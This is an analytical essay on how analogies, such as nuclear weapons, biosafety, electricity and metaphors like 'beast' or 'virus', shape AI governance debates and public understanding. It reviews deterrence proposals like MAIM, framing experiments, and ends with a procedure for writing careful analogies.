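*AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (Matthijs Maas, Institute for Law & AI, 2023) lists 55 analogies for AI, grouped by whether they describe what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (an evolutionary process, autocomplete), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal), what people use it for (a weapon, the new electricity) or what side effects it has (a pollutant, a source of catastrophic risk).

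Maas argues that such comparisons influence policy at five stages. They affect which technologies people develop, how academics study their effects, which problems reach the political agenda, which solutions policymakers consider, and how legislators and courts treat the technology. In the early 1950s, for example, Soviet campaigners attacked cybernetics as a bourgeois pseudoscience. Soviet researchers came to treat computers only as aids to human thought, and put less effort into building machines that might think. At the last stage, a US court might compare a chatbot to a search engine, and a law that protects websites from liability for other people's content could then cover it. If the court instead decides that the chatbot creates its own content, the company may be liable for what the chatbot writes.

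The influence of analogies has limits. In a 2011 experiment that Maas describes, people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured tougher policing, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. But most people in both groups still preferred tougher policing.

Maas suggests asking which features of AI a comparison emphasises, which it hides, what else people could have compared AI to, and what each choice implies for regulation. He advises against looking for the one correct metaphor, and in his view a metaphor can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That view is reasonable for a comparison that directs attention to a problem, but too lenient for a precedent, because "inspections will work, as they did for uranium" is a prediction and may be false.

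### Arms control

Nuclear weapons are the precedent researchers have studied most closely. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. Several proposals give advanced computer chips the role that uranium and plutonium play in nuclear agreements. "Chips for Peace", modelled on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", would have member states regulate their own leading developers, share the benefits of AI widely, and withhold essential inputs from states that don't join.

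Nuclear controls work partly because a bomb needs material that is hard to make and that inspectors can measure. The International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, may be enough for one weapon. Producing that much usually takes thousands of centrifuges. Inspectors can also tell fuel from bomb material, because most power stations use uranium enriched to less than 5% and weapons use about 90%.

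The supply of advanced chips is at least as concentrated as the supply of uranium. One Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, whereas more than a dozen countries mine uranium. In this respect, the nuclear precedent fits AI well.

The nuclear analogy fits less well over time. Sytsma (2026) points out in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that once somebody has demonstrated an AI capability, reproducing it tends to get cheaper as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. If a dangerous capability costs $1 billion to reproduce today and the cost falls by two thirds every year, it will cost about $12 million after four years, which thousands of companies could afford. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb doesn't fall like this. US officials faced the problem of rapidly improving hardware in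 the 1990s, when they restricted exports of "high-performance computers" above a fixed speed. By 1999, Apple was advertising a desktop computer as so powerful that the government controlled its export.

A finished model is also much easier to steal than uranium. Even the largest version of Llama 3.1 fits on one hard drive. Copying a model's parameters leaves the original in place, so an inventory wouldn't reveal the theft as it could if 25 kilograms of uranium were missing. The thief still needs chips to run the copy, but far fewer than it took to train the model.

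AI development is only partly visible to outsiders. Seismometers around the world recorded all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Satellites can likewise find a large data centre, but they cannot see what its chips are calculating. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that measurements of what it can do are often badly off. AI also has no good equivalent of the gap between reactor fuel, enriched to about 5%, and weapons-grade uranium, enriched to about 90%. The European Union's AI Act sets a rough threshold based on the computing used in training, but a newer model below it can be more capable than an older one above it.

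Even for nuclear weapons, these physical conditions weren't enough. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international organisation control of the raw materials and all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. One study in Hatz's review concludes that Soviet leaders saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. It contrasts the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading further. The study predicts no similar agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean.

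The precedent therefore gives reasonable support for controls on the supply of chips, at least for some years. It gives weaker support for inspections of data centres, and almost no reason to think that anyone could recover a model after copies had spread.

Hatz argues that critics who list differences between nuclear weapons and AI overlook other uses of the comparison. It provides concepts for describing rivalry between states. It also makes ambitious plans acceptable to discuss, since great powers once seriously considered handing over a monopoly on the bomb. One example is enough here because it only has to show that powers can consider such plans. The comparison can also warn against what failed, but a warning needs the same check as a recommendation. Hatz lists growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, secrecy and domestic politics among the reasons for the Baruch Plan's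 failure. Anyone who concludes from that failure that rivals will reject an unequal AI treaty has to show that inequality mattered more than these other reasons.

### Deterrence by sabotage

During the Cold War, each superpower could have destroyed the other even after a surprise attack, a situation known as mutual assured destruction. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the logic with a formula. A first strike succeeds with probability π and wins something worth V. Otherwise it brings on destruction that costs D, and the strike itself costs I. The attacker breaks even when

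πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

V* is the minimum value victory must have for striking to make sense. If D is 100, I is 1 and π is 0.5, V* is 102. If the other side puts missiles on submarines and π falls to 0.1, V* rises to 910. Doubling D then raises V* to 1,810, so the more terrible a war would be, the stronger the reason to wait.

The paper argues that this reasoning fails in a race to build AI as capable as people. The paper assumes that the winner will dominate so completely that the loser can't strike back. Waiting also doesn't make a catastrophe less likely, because the rival carries on.

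In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed that states threaten to sabotage any project in another state that seems about to produce superintelligence. The sabotage would begin with covert interference and could go as far as missile strikes on data centres. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD).

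In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence effective, including unmistakable attacks, a clear culprit and a retaliatory force that survives. They judge that four fail for AI and the other three are uncertain.

Detection is one of the four. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that the United States could err in either direction. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence. Or it might miss a breakthrough that needs few chips, much as DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that took much less hardware than its American rivals, surprised many officials in January 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race dangerous and that their plan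 would improve visibility through inspections. But *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that this is circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade a rival to accept inspections, and without inspections a state can't tell when to carry out the threat.

Critics also ask where the threshold lies. A missile launch is a single event, whereas companies automate AI research gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at large numbers of AI systems doing AI research without human involvement. MIRI thinks this would leave very little time to react, while Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years. They add that deterrence can work without an exact line, since no rival has tested how destructive a cyberattack on America's power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. But this example differs from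 AI development in a relevant way, because everybody recognises an attack on a power grid as hostile, while training a better model is ordinary business.

Hendrycks and Khoja have a good reply to the objection that MAIM lacks the assured retaliation that made MAD work. In their plan, a state acts first and stops the rival's project by sabotage, so it doesn't need a force that can survive an attack, and the sabotage can succeed even if nobody learns who was responsible. But the saboteur now has to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a 2018 US policy review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China might therefore decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than nuclear war.

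Sabotage may also merely delay a project. MIRI cites an estimate that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment, affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. It also reports that in exercises where players act as governments, the United States and China often sabotage each other's AI projects, and both projects continue more slowly. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add that if states protected their projects well against everything short of missiles, the only threat left would be missiles, and that situation would be dangerously unstable.

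Hendrycks and Khoja say that the parallel with nuclear deterrence was "pedagogical" and that their case rests on AI's own features. Removing the parallel shows that some of their claims do rest on those features.

| Claim | Does it need the nuclear comparison? |
|---|---|
| A state that expects a rival's AI to leave it powerless has a strong reason to sabotage the project | No, it rests on what states want and what AI could do |
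| Sabotage is feasible | No, it rests on the size of data centres, weak security and fragile supply chains |
| Governments may come to see a race to superintelligence as aggression | A little, since they note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930 |
| The arrangement can be stable even if some of its conditions are shaky | Largely, since they point out that MAD lasted although its assumptions were under strain |

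Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is attractive as a policy because of the claim that deterrence between AI rivals can last. "Superintelligence Strategy" supports this claim with measures such as inspections and agreed steps of escalation, but AI rivals have not tried these, so the main evidence for the claim is the record of nuclear deterrence.

Hendrycks and Khoja make a closer comparison, between MAIM and American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Both involve sabotage before a weapon exists. But the United States and China could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iran could not do.

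In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates MAIM's chances without relying on a precedent. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that it will respond with sabotage serious enough to delay American AI by six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. He considers nuclear weapons as weapons that both countries own and might use, not as an analogy for AI, so someone who rejects every comparison between AI and the bomb still has to take them into account.

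The Cold War can also support nearly the opposite policy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry and recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise proposes resilience and mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, want states to avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals take it as an escalation. In the Cold War, states protected their missiles from attack but left their cities exposed. Whether a data centre should be protected or left vulnerable therefore depends partly on whether it corresponds to a missile or a city, and the precedent doesn't settle that.

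### Manheim on biological risk

People who work on AI risk also borrow from the control of diseases and biological weapons. Manheim (2024) argues in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* that the differences matter more than the similarities. Pathogens attack bodies, which change slowly and have evolved defences. AI could do harm through computers, courts, markets or power supplies, few of which developed to withstand attack. A commenter objected that pathogens can also attack crops and ecosystems, and Manheim answered that those hosts are similarly well adapted.

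He also compares the two fields' institutions. Biology has an international ban on biological weapons, known bodies that receive reports of disease, and safety standards that researchers tend to accept because their own health depends on them. As of May 2024, when he wrote, AI had no international ban on dangerous systems and no body to receive accident reports.

These differences don't all count against borrowing from biology. The lack of anywhere to report AI accidents is a reason to copy biology's reporting system, since the purpose of copying it is to fill that gap. The European Union has since required developers of the most capable general models to report serious incidents. The difference in what can be attacked is more of an obstacle. Vaccines and hospitals protect against many diseases because the target is always a body, but no single defence could protect courts, markets and power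 grids.

Manheim adds that differences are a reason for caution but not, on their own, a reason to reject similar measures. Another commenter argued, much as Hanson did with the hammer, that nobody can weigh differences against similarities without knowing what the comparison is for. Manheim replied that in practice people do make sweeping claims, such as that governments should regulate AI the way they regulate pathogens. He didn't object to narrower claims, such as that COVID-19 showed the benefit of acting early against something that grows exponentially. The two positions are close, but the commenter's is the better general rule.

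In 2023, Anthropic introduced "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on the four biosafety levels for laboratories. The idea that more dangerous work needs stricter precautions makes sense without reference to biology. But a laboratory usually knows which organism it is handling and can look up the right level, whereas an AI developer has to test a model to find out what it can do. MIRI notes that a model's abilities can also grow considerably after its main training. The success of biosafety levels is therefore little reason to trust that a developer will assign its model the right level.

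### Electricity and "normal technology"

Nuclear and biological precedents both suggest that governments should act before a disaster. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, uses the less alarming precedent of electricity, which transformed the economy slowly. Factory owners who only replaced a central steam engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came about forty years after the first power stations opened, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory.

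Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products, and both from the slower process of people and organisations adapting to those products. They expect this adaptation to take decades, particularly where mistakes have serious consequences. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Because slow change would give society time to respond, they recommend making institutions more resilient and oppose policies that would keep powerful AI in a few hands.

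The electricity precedent depends on at least two conditions. First, most of the benefit must come only after people reorganise their work, which is plausible for a hospital but much less so for a programmer who can paste an error message into a chatbot. Second, the technology must be unable to do the reorganising itself. Electricity couldn't redesign a factory, but a sufficiently capable AI system might.

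Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts rapid AI progress, disputed both conditions in their reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They argued that people were already adopting chatbots unusually fast, even for medical and legal work, and that AI could speed up AI research inside a company before it spread through the rest of the economy.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered that counting users exaggerates adoption. Before the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users were using its more capable reasoning models on a given day. They also said that "normal" didn't mean the effects would be small or predictable. In a joint statement later that year, the two sides agreed that AI would behave as a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, and that such a system, if it arrived soon, would not be normal.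 This limits electricity as a precedent to AI that is less capable than that, and the main remaining disagreement is about the arrival of such a system.

Evidence from 2026 supports the critics in one important industry, AI engineering. In October, Rendall and colleagues wrote that AI coding agents had taken on a crucial role there, which they saw as arguably an early stage of AI improving itself. Adoption could be fast because a computer can test code in minutes and the companies that use the agents also build them. Neither condition holds in most of the economy. Rendall and colleagues also report the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. Electricity is therefore a better precedent for hospitals and factories than for AI companies, which are the critics' main worry.

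The precedent's value also depends on the policy's goal. The Center for a New American Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) objects to comparisons with the Manhattan Project because AI has no clear endpoint like a finished bomb. It recommends a long effort to bring AI into classrooms, factories and armed forces. That is sensible advice for a government that wants economic growth, but one trying to prevent a particular dangerous system may care about a single training run, which does have an end.

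### When a precedent fails

A failed precedent removes a reason for a policy but doesn't support the opposite conclusion. If inspectors can't track AI models as they track uranium, they might still find another way to monitor them, and the difference doesn't make AI less dangerous. If electricity is a poor guide to how fast AI will spread, that isn't a reason to expect sudden change.

Knowing that a weapon lacks the conditions behind nuclear controls is not enough to predict how well a treaty will control it, as the treaties on chemical and biological weapons show. Neither could work by restricting a scarce material like enriched uranium, because ordinary factories and laboratories can make these weapons from widely available ingredients. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors who visit chemical plants, and by 2023 its members had destroyed every stockpile they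 had declared, although Syria used nerve gas after joining. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme after signing it.

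## Explaining AI by analogy without misleading

Someone who cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for an AI treaty is offering a reason, and critics can check whether the same conditions hold for AI. People seldom check a comparison offered only as an illustration, since a flaw in it doesn't weaken the claim it explains. But an illustration might still lead readers to believe things the writer never argued for.

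### Crime as a beast or a virus

Much of the evidence on this comes from experiments about subjects other than AI. In the best known, which Maas's review of AI metaphors mentions, people read about crime presented as a "beast" or a "virus". *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011) describes five versions of it, each using a short report on rising crime in the invented city of Addison.

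In the original version, half the readers saw a text that called crime a wild beast preying on Addison, and the other half saw one that called it a virus infecting the city. Both texts gave the same crime figures. Readers then suggested what Addison should do. Two coders, who didn't know which text each reader had seen, sorted the suggestions into enforcement (more police, harsher penalties) and social reform (better schools, less poverty). In two of the versions, readers instead chose one of four areas to investigate, two of which concerned enforcement.

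| How readers met the metaphor | Answers counted | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid phrases throughout the report | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| One word in the opening sentence | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| No metaphor, but readers first gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" | 220 | 64% | 65% |
| One word in the opening sentence, then a choice of area to investigate | 178 | 40% | 22% |
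| One word in the closing sentence, then a choice of area to investigate | 172 | 31% | 36% |

Just having the word in mind made no difference, and neither did a metaphor at the end of the text. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor affects how readers interpret what follows, such as a remark that the city's "defense systems have weakened". For comparison, Republicans favoured enforcement only about 8 percentage points more often than other participants.

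Few readers thought the metaphor had influenced them. Between 3% and 15% named it as the most influential part of the report, and most named the crime figures. Many of those who thought the metaphor had not influenced them may have been right, because an 18-point gap can arise if fewer than one reader in five gives a different answer. A different answer isn't necessarily a mistake either, since a reader could reasonably take "beast" as a hint that the crimes were violent.

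### The failed replications and the reply

In a later version of the experiment, Thibodeau and Boroditsky had readers choose from a list of policies (*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, 2013). Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers repeated this version four times and added a group who read that crime was a "problem" (*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, 2014). They found no effect of the metaphor in any of the experiments, which had 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 participants. In the largest, they scored each reader's top two policies from 0 (both social reform) to 2 (both enforcement). The averages were 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". In two of the experiments, people also gave their preferences before reading, and reading about crime moved those preferences towards enforcement whichever word the text used.

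Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the meaning of one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, had changed. In 2011, 35 people had rated these programmes at 59 on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement). By 2014, a new group of 242 rated them at 37. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore counted neighbourhood watch as reform and pooled part of Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with new data. They found that 34.0% of "beast" readers chose enforcement, compared with 29.6% of "virus" readers. Under the old classification, "virus" readers appeared keener on enforcement.

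The new classification is reasonable, but a result that reverses when one answer changes category is weak evidence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky also ran a cleaner experiment, in which 521 people chose between more street patrols and better education. Of those who read the "beast" version, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who read the "virus" version. This gap was less than half the size of the original one and only just statistically significant.

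A wider collection of experiments suggests that such effects are real but small. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 studies, with 34,783 participants in total, that compared metaphorical political messages with non-metaphorical ones. On average, the metaphor moved people's answers by 0.11 standard deviations, enough to shift an even split to about 54 to 46. The original crime result would be about 0.4 on this scale, though it compares two metaphors with each other, not with neutral text. Brugman and colleagues also found signs that journals had favoured studies with larger effects, so the true average may be lower.

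Metaphorical words alone had an effect of only 0.04. The effect was 0.22 when the whole message followed the comparison, as when election coverage reports who is ahead in the polls without using the word "race". A writer who deletes "arms race" from an article about AI but still reports only which country is winning has therefore probably removed the less influential part of the comparison.

### Metaphors for AI

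Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, collected Americans' own metaphors for AI. Each month for twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024, they asked about 1,000 people to complete the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___". The samples matched the US population by age, gender, education and ethnicity. The researchers removed some answers, including those that ChatGPT might have written, which left 11,790 metaphors. Software grouped similar answers, and the researchers merged the groups into 20 main metaphors. These included a tool, a brain, a thief, a god and a "synthesizer", which covered answers such as a chef combining ingredients.

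The researchers also used language models to score how human-like, warm and competent each metaphor made AI seem. Human-likeness rose by 34% over the period and warmth by 41%. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of such research, reports that the journal version, published in January 2026, found that perceived competence declined.

People who called AI a god or a brain tended to trust it more and be more willing to use it, while those who called it a thief tended to trust it less. Together, the metaphors and the scores accounted for 21% of the variation in trust and 18% of the variation in willingness to use AI. The study can't show that metaphors manipulate trust, though Making Science Public treats it as evidence that they can. An illustrator who believes a company trained a model on her drawings without permission may call AI a thief because she already distrusts it,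 and changing her metaphor wouldn't necessarily make her trust it more.

Testing whether descriptions of AI affect opinions requires randomly assigning people to read different descriptions. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) did this with human-like language. Its 815 American participants answered questions about AI before and after reading several pages about it. Some read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Two other groups read about the systems that recommend films and products, one in human-like language and the other in plain language.

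Hou and colleagues tested whether the wording changed thirteen opinions, including who is responsible when AI does harm, whether people will lose control of it and whether it will replace doctors. When they combined the results for the two kinds of system, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on twelve of the opinions and was inconclusive on the other. Two earlier experiments they cite also found no overall effect of human-like or trust-related wording on people's judgements of AI products.

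A fifth group, of 97 people, read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. One article said that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons", but we can't attribute these changes to that comparison, because the group also read many other warnings and nobody read the same articles without it.

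So reading human-like words once seems to have little effect, though Hou and colleagues note that repeated exposure could have more, and that even small shifts may matter across a very large audience. Their experiment changed the wording of a description but not what AI was compared with. A different experiment could tell one group that AI is like a chimpanzee and another that it is like Google Maps, and the crime experiments are a reason to expect at least a small effect.

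### Understanding and the feeling of understanding

An illustration can also mislead readers without changing their opinions. Critics object that an illustration that doesn't match how AI works gives people only a feeling of understanding. Similarly, critics of Cotra's chimpanzee analogy suspected speakers of choosing an animal for the feeling it evokes.

A chatbot that isn't searching for documents produces its answers from patterns stored in its parameters, so it may recommend a book that nobody ever wrote. Comparing the chatbot to a library, a comparison that Cheng and colleagues mention, makes it feel familiar but misleads people about this well-known fault. They will expect every answer to come from a page somewhere and every error to come from a bad book.

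Psychologists have some evidence that people confuse ease with understanding. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) review studies in which people gave more weight to information that was easier to take in, but add that the relationship isn't always so simple. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain, step by step, how the devices worked.

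One reply is that most people need something concrete to start from. Thibodeau and Boroditsky describe an older experiment in which people read an abstract account of a procedure. Those who knew beforehand that it was about washing clothes understood and remembered it best, while those who learned this afterwards or not at all could make little sense of it. A reader who meets "parameters" and "gradient descent" without something concrete to relate them to may be similarly confused, and may stop reading.

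This is a good reason to use illustrations, but not inaccurate ones. A 1983 study of how people understand electricity suggests a way to tell whether an illustration has helped. People who thought of current as flowing water did better on questions about combinations of batteries, while those who thought of it as a crowd passing through gates did better on questions about resistors. Each illustration helped people understand part of the subject, since they could use it to answer new questions. Someone explaining AI can apply the same test by asking listeners what they now expect a chatbot to do when it doesn't know the answer.

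Analogies are also a quick way to find out where people disagree. In 2020 The Economist wrote on Twitter that Americans liked their postal service "despite billions in losses". A user replied that the post office is a service, and that nobody says the military loses $750 billion a year. The reply doesn't settle how much Americans should spend on their post, but it shows that The Economist was judging the post office as a business. When one person compares AI to a chimpanzee and another compares it to a golden retriever, they can quickly discover that they disagree about what training selects for. They lose this benefit if they keep offering animal comparisons instead of discussing training.

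Defenders of illustrations add that plain description also contains comparisons, which readers have stopped noticing. In a 2022 paper for designers, discussed in an overview on Making Science Public, Murray-Rust, Nicenboim and Lockton argue that "learning" suggests that a model generalises as people do, and that "bias" suggests that an unbiased model is possible. The same overview quotes the researcher Jack Stilgoe on a headline warning that AI could be on a dangerous path without guardrails. He asked whether guardrails would help, or whether we should move to a different path. Even the supposedly neutral text in one version of Steen and colleagues' experiments called crime a problem "ravaging" the city.

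Every description of AI may well contain a hidden comparison, but some mislead less than others. "The program changes each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error" faintly suggests movement, but a reader can use it to work out what the program will do next. "The program learns from its mistakes" is easier to read, but it could also describe a person who feels embarrassed and resolves to be more careful.

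Some researchers, including Olivia Guest, argue that words such as "learn" and "reason" are harmful because they distort how people see AI systems. Hou and colleagues' results are evidence against human-like wording having a large immediate effect on opinions. They are weaker evidence against this objection, because the experiment didn't test whether such wording left readers with a worse understanding of how the systems work.

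### A procedure for writers

A writer can keep most of the benefits of an illustration by taking five precautions:

1. State the claim first, without the comparison.
2. Say which feature of the source is meant to match the target.
3. Name the first place where the comparison breaks.
4. Offer a second comparison that pulls the other way.
5. Draw no new conclusions from the picture.

Stating the claim before the analogy forces the writer to have a claim and lets readers check the analogy against it. The crime experiments slightly support this order, since the metaphor had no effect when it came last. If the claim is too abstract to follow on its own, a concrete example will often help more than an analogy. A book title invented by a chatbot, for instance, is easier to grasp than a sentence about unreliable outputs, and it is an actual case of what the writer is describing.

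When a writer names the feature that AI shares with something else, readers don't have to guess it. "AI is like electricity" could mean that AI will be everywhere, that it will spread slowly, or that it can kill people who handle it carelessly. "Like electricity, AI may take decades to change how factories work" is much harder to misunderstand.

Every analogy fails in many places, and listing them all would obscure the explanation. A writer should mention the difference most likely to mislead readers when they reason from the analogy. When a bathtub is used to illustrate carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, that difference is how quickly each responds.

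A second comparison is useful when the first conveys a mood as well as a meaning. Cotra could have followed her chimpanzee comparison with her critics' comparison to a golden retriever. The writer should say what each comparison gets right, as a teacher would when comparing electricity to both water and crowds. Otherwise readers may conclude that AI is halfway between a chimpanzee and a dog, which neither comparison supports.

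The rule against new conclusions is the easiest to break, because a good analogy keeps bringing them to mind. Readers will also draw some that the writer never intended. Flusberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read about a man whose cancer was described as either a "battle" or a "journey". The battle group agreed more strongly with fatalistic statements, such as that people who are meant to get cancer will get it whatever they do. The researchers who ran the experiment suggested that battles bring surrender to mind, which is presumably not what people want when they use the word to encourage patients. A writer can't prevent every such inference, but can avoid drawing more from the analogy.

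### One passage before and after

Here is an invented passage of a kind that is common in introductions to AI:

> A chatbot is like a librarian who has read every book in the world. It will find the answer to anything you ask. Librarians get better with experience, so its mistakes will soon disappear, and until then it will tell you when it doesn't know.

The passage begins as an illustration and ends as an argument. Its last sentence makes two predictions about chatbots, and the only support for either is what librarians are like. Rewritten by the five steps, it might read:

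> A chatbot can give a false answer that sounds as confident as a true one, so anything important is worth checking. Unless it searches for documents, it answers from patterns stored during training. In this respect it resembles a well-read person answering from memory, who may fill a gap with something plausible. But a chatbot may not hesitate when it guesses, as a person often does. When it does search, it is more like a research assistant who gives you the documents along with a summary, so you can compare the two.

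The claim and the practical advice now come before any comparison. The passage states the one way a chatbot resembles a well-read person, which is that both fill gaps. The comparison fails on hesitation, which most of us rely on to spot a guess. The comparison to a research assistant is more reassuring, and the passage includes the conditions under which it applies. Even if a critic shows that chatbots are nothing like well-read people, the advice to check important answers still stands.

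The two predictions are gone. Chatbots may well make fewer mistakes in future, but a writer who wants to say so should cite tests of successive models. Tests would also show how often a particular chatbot admits that it doesn't know.

The new version is about twice as long as the old one, too long for a headline or caption. There, the writer can drop both comparisons and just say that chatbots can sound sure and be wrong.
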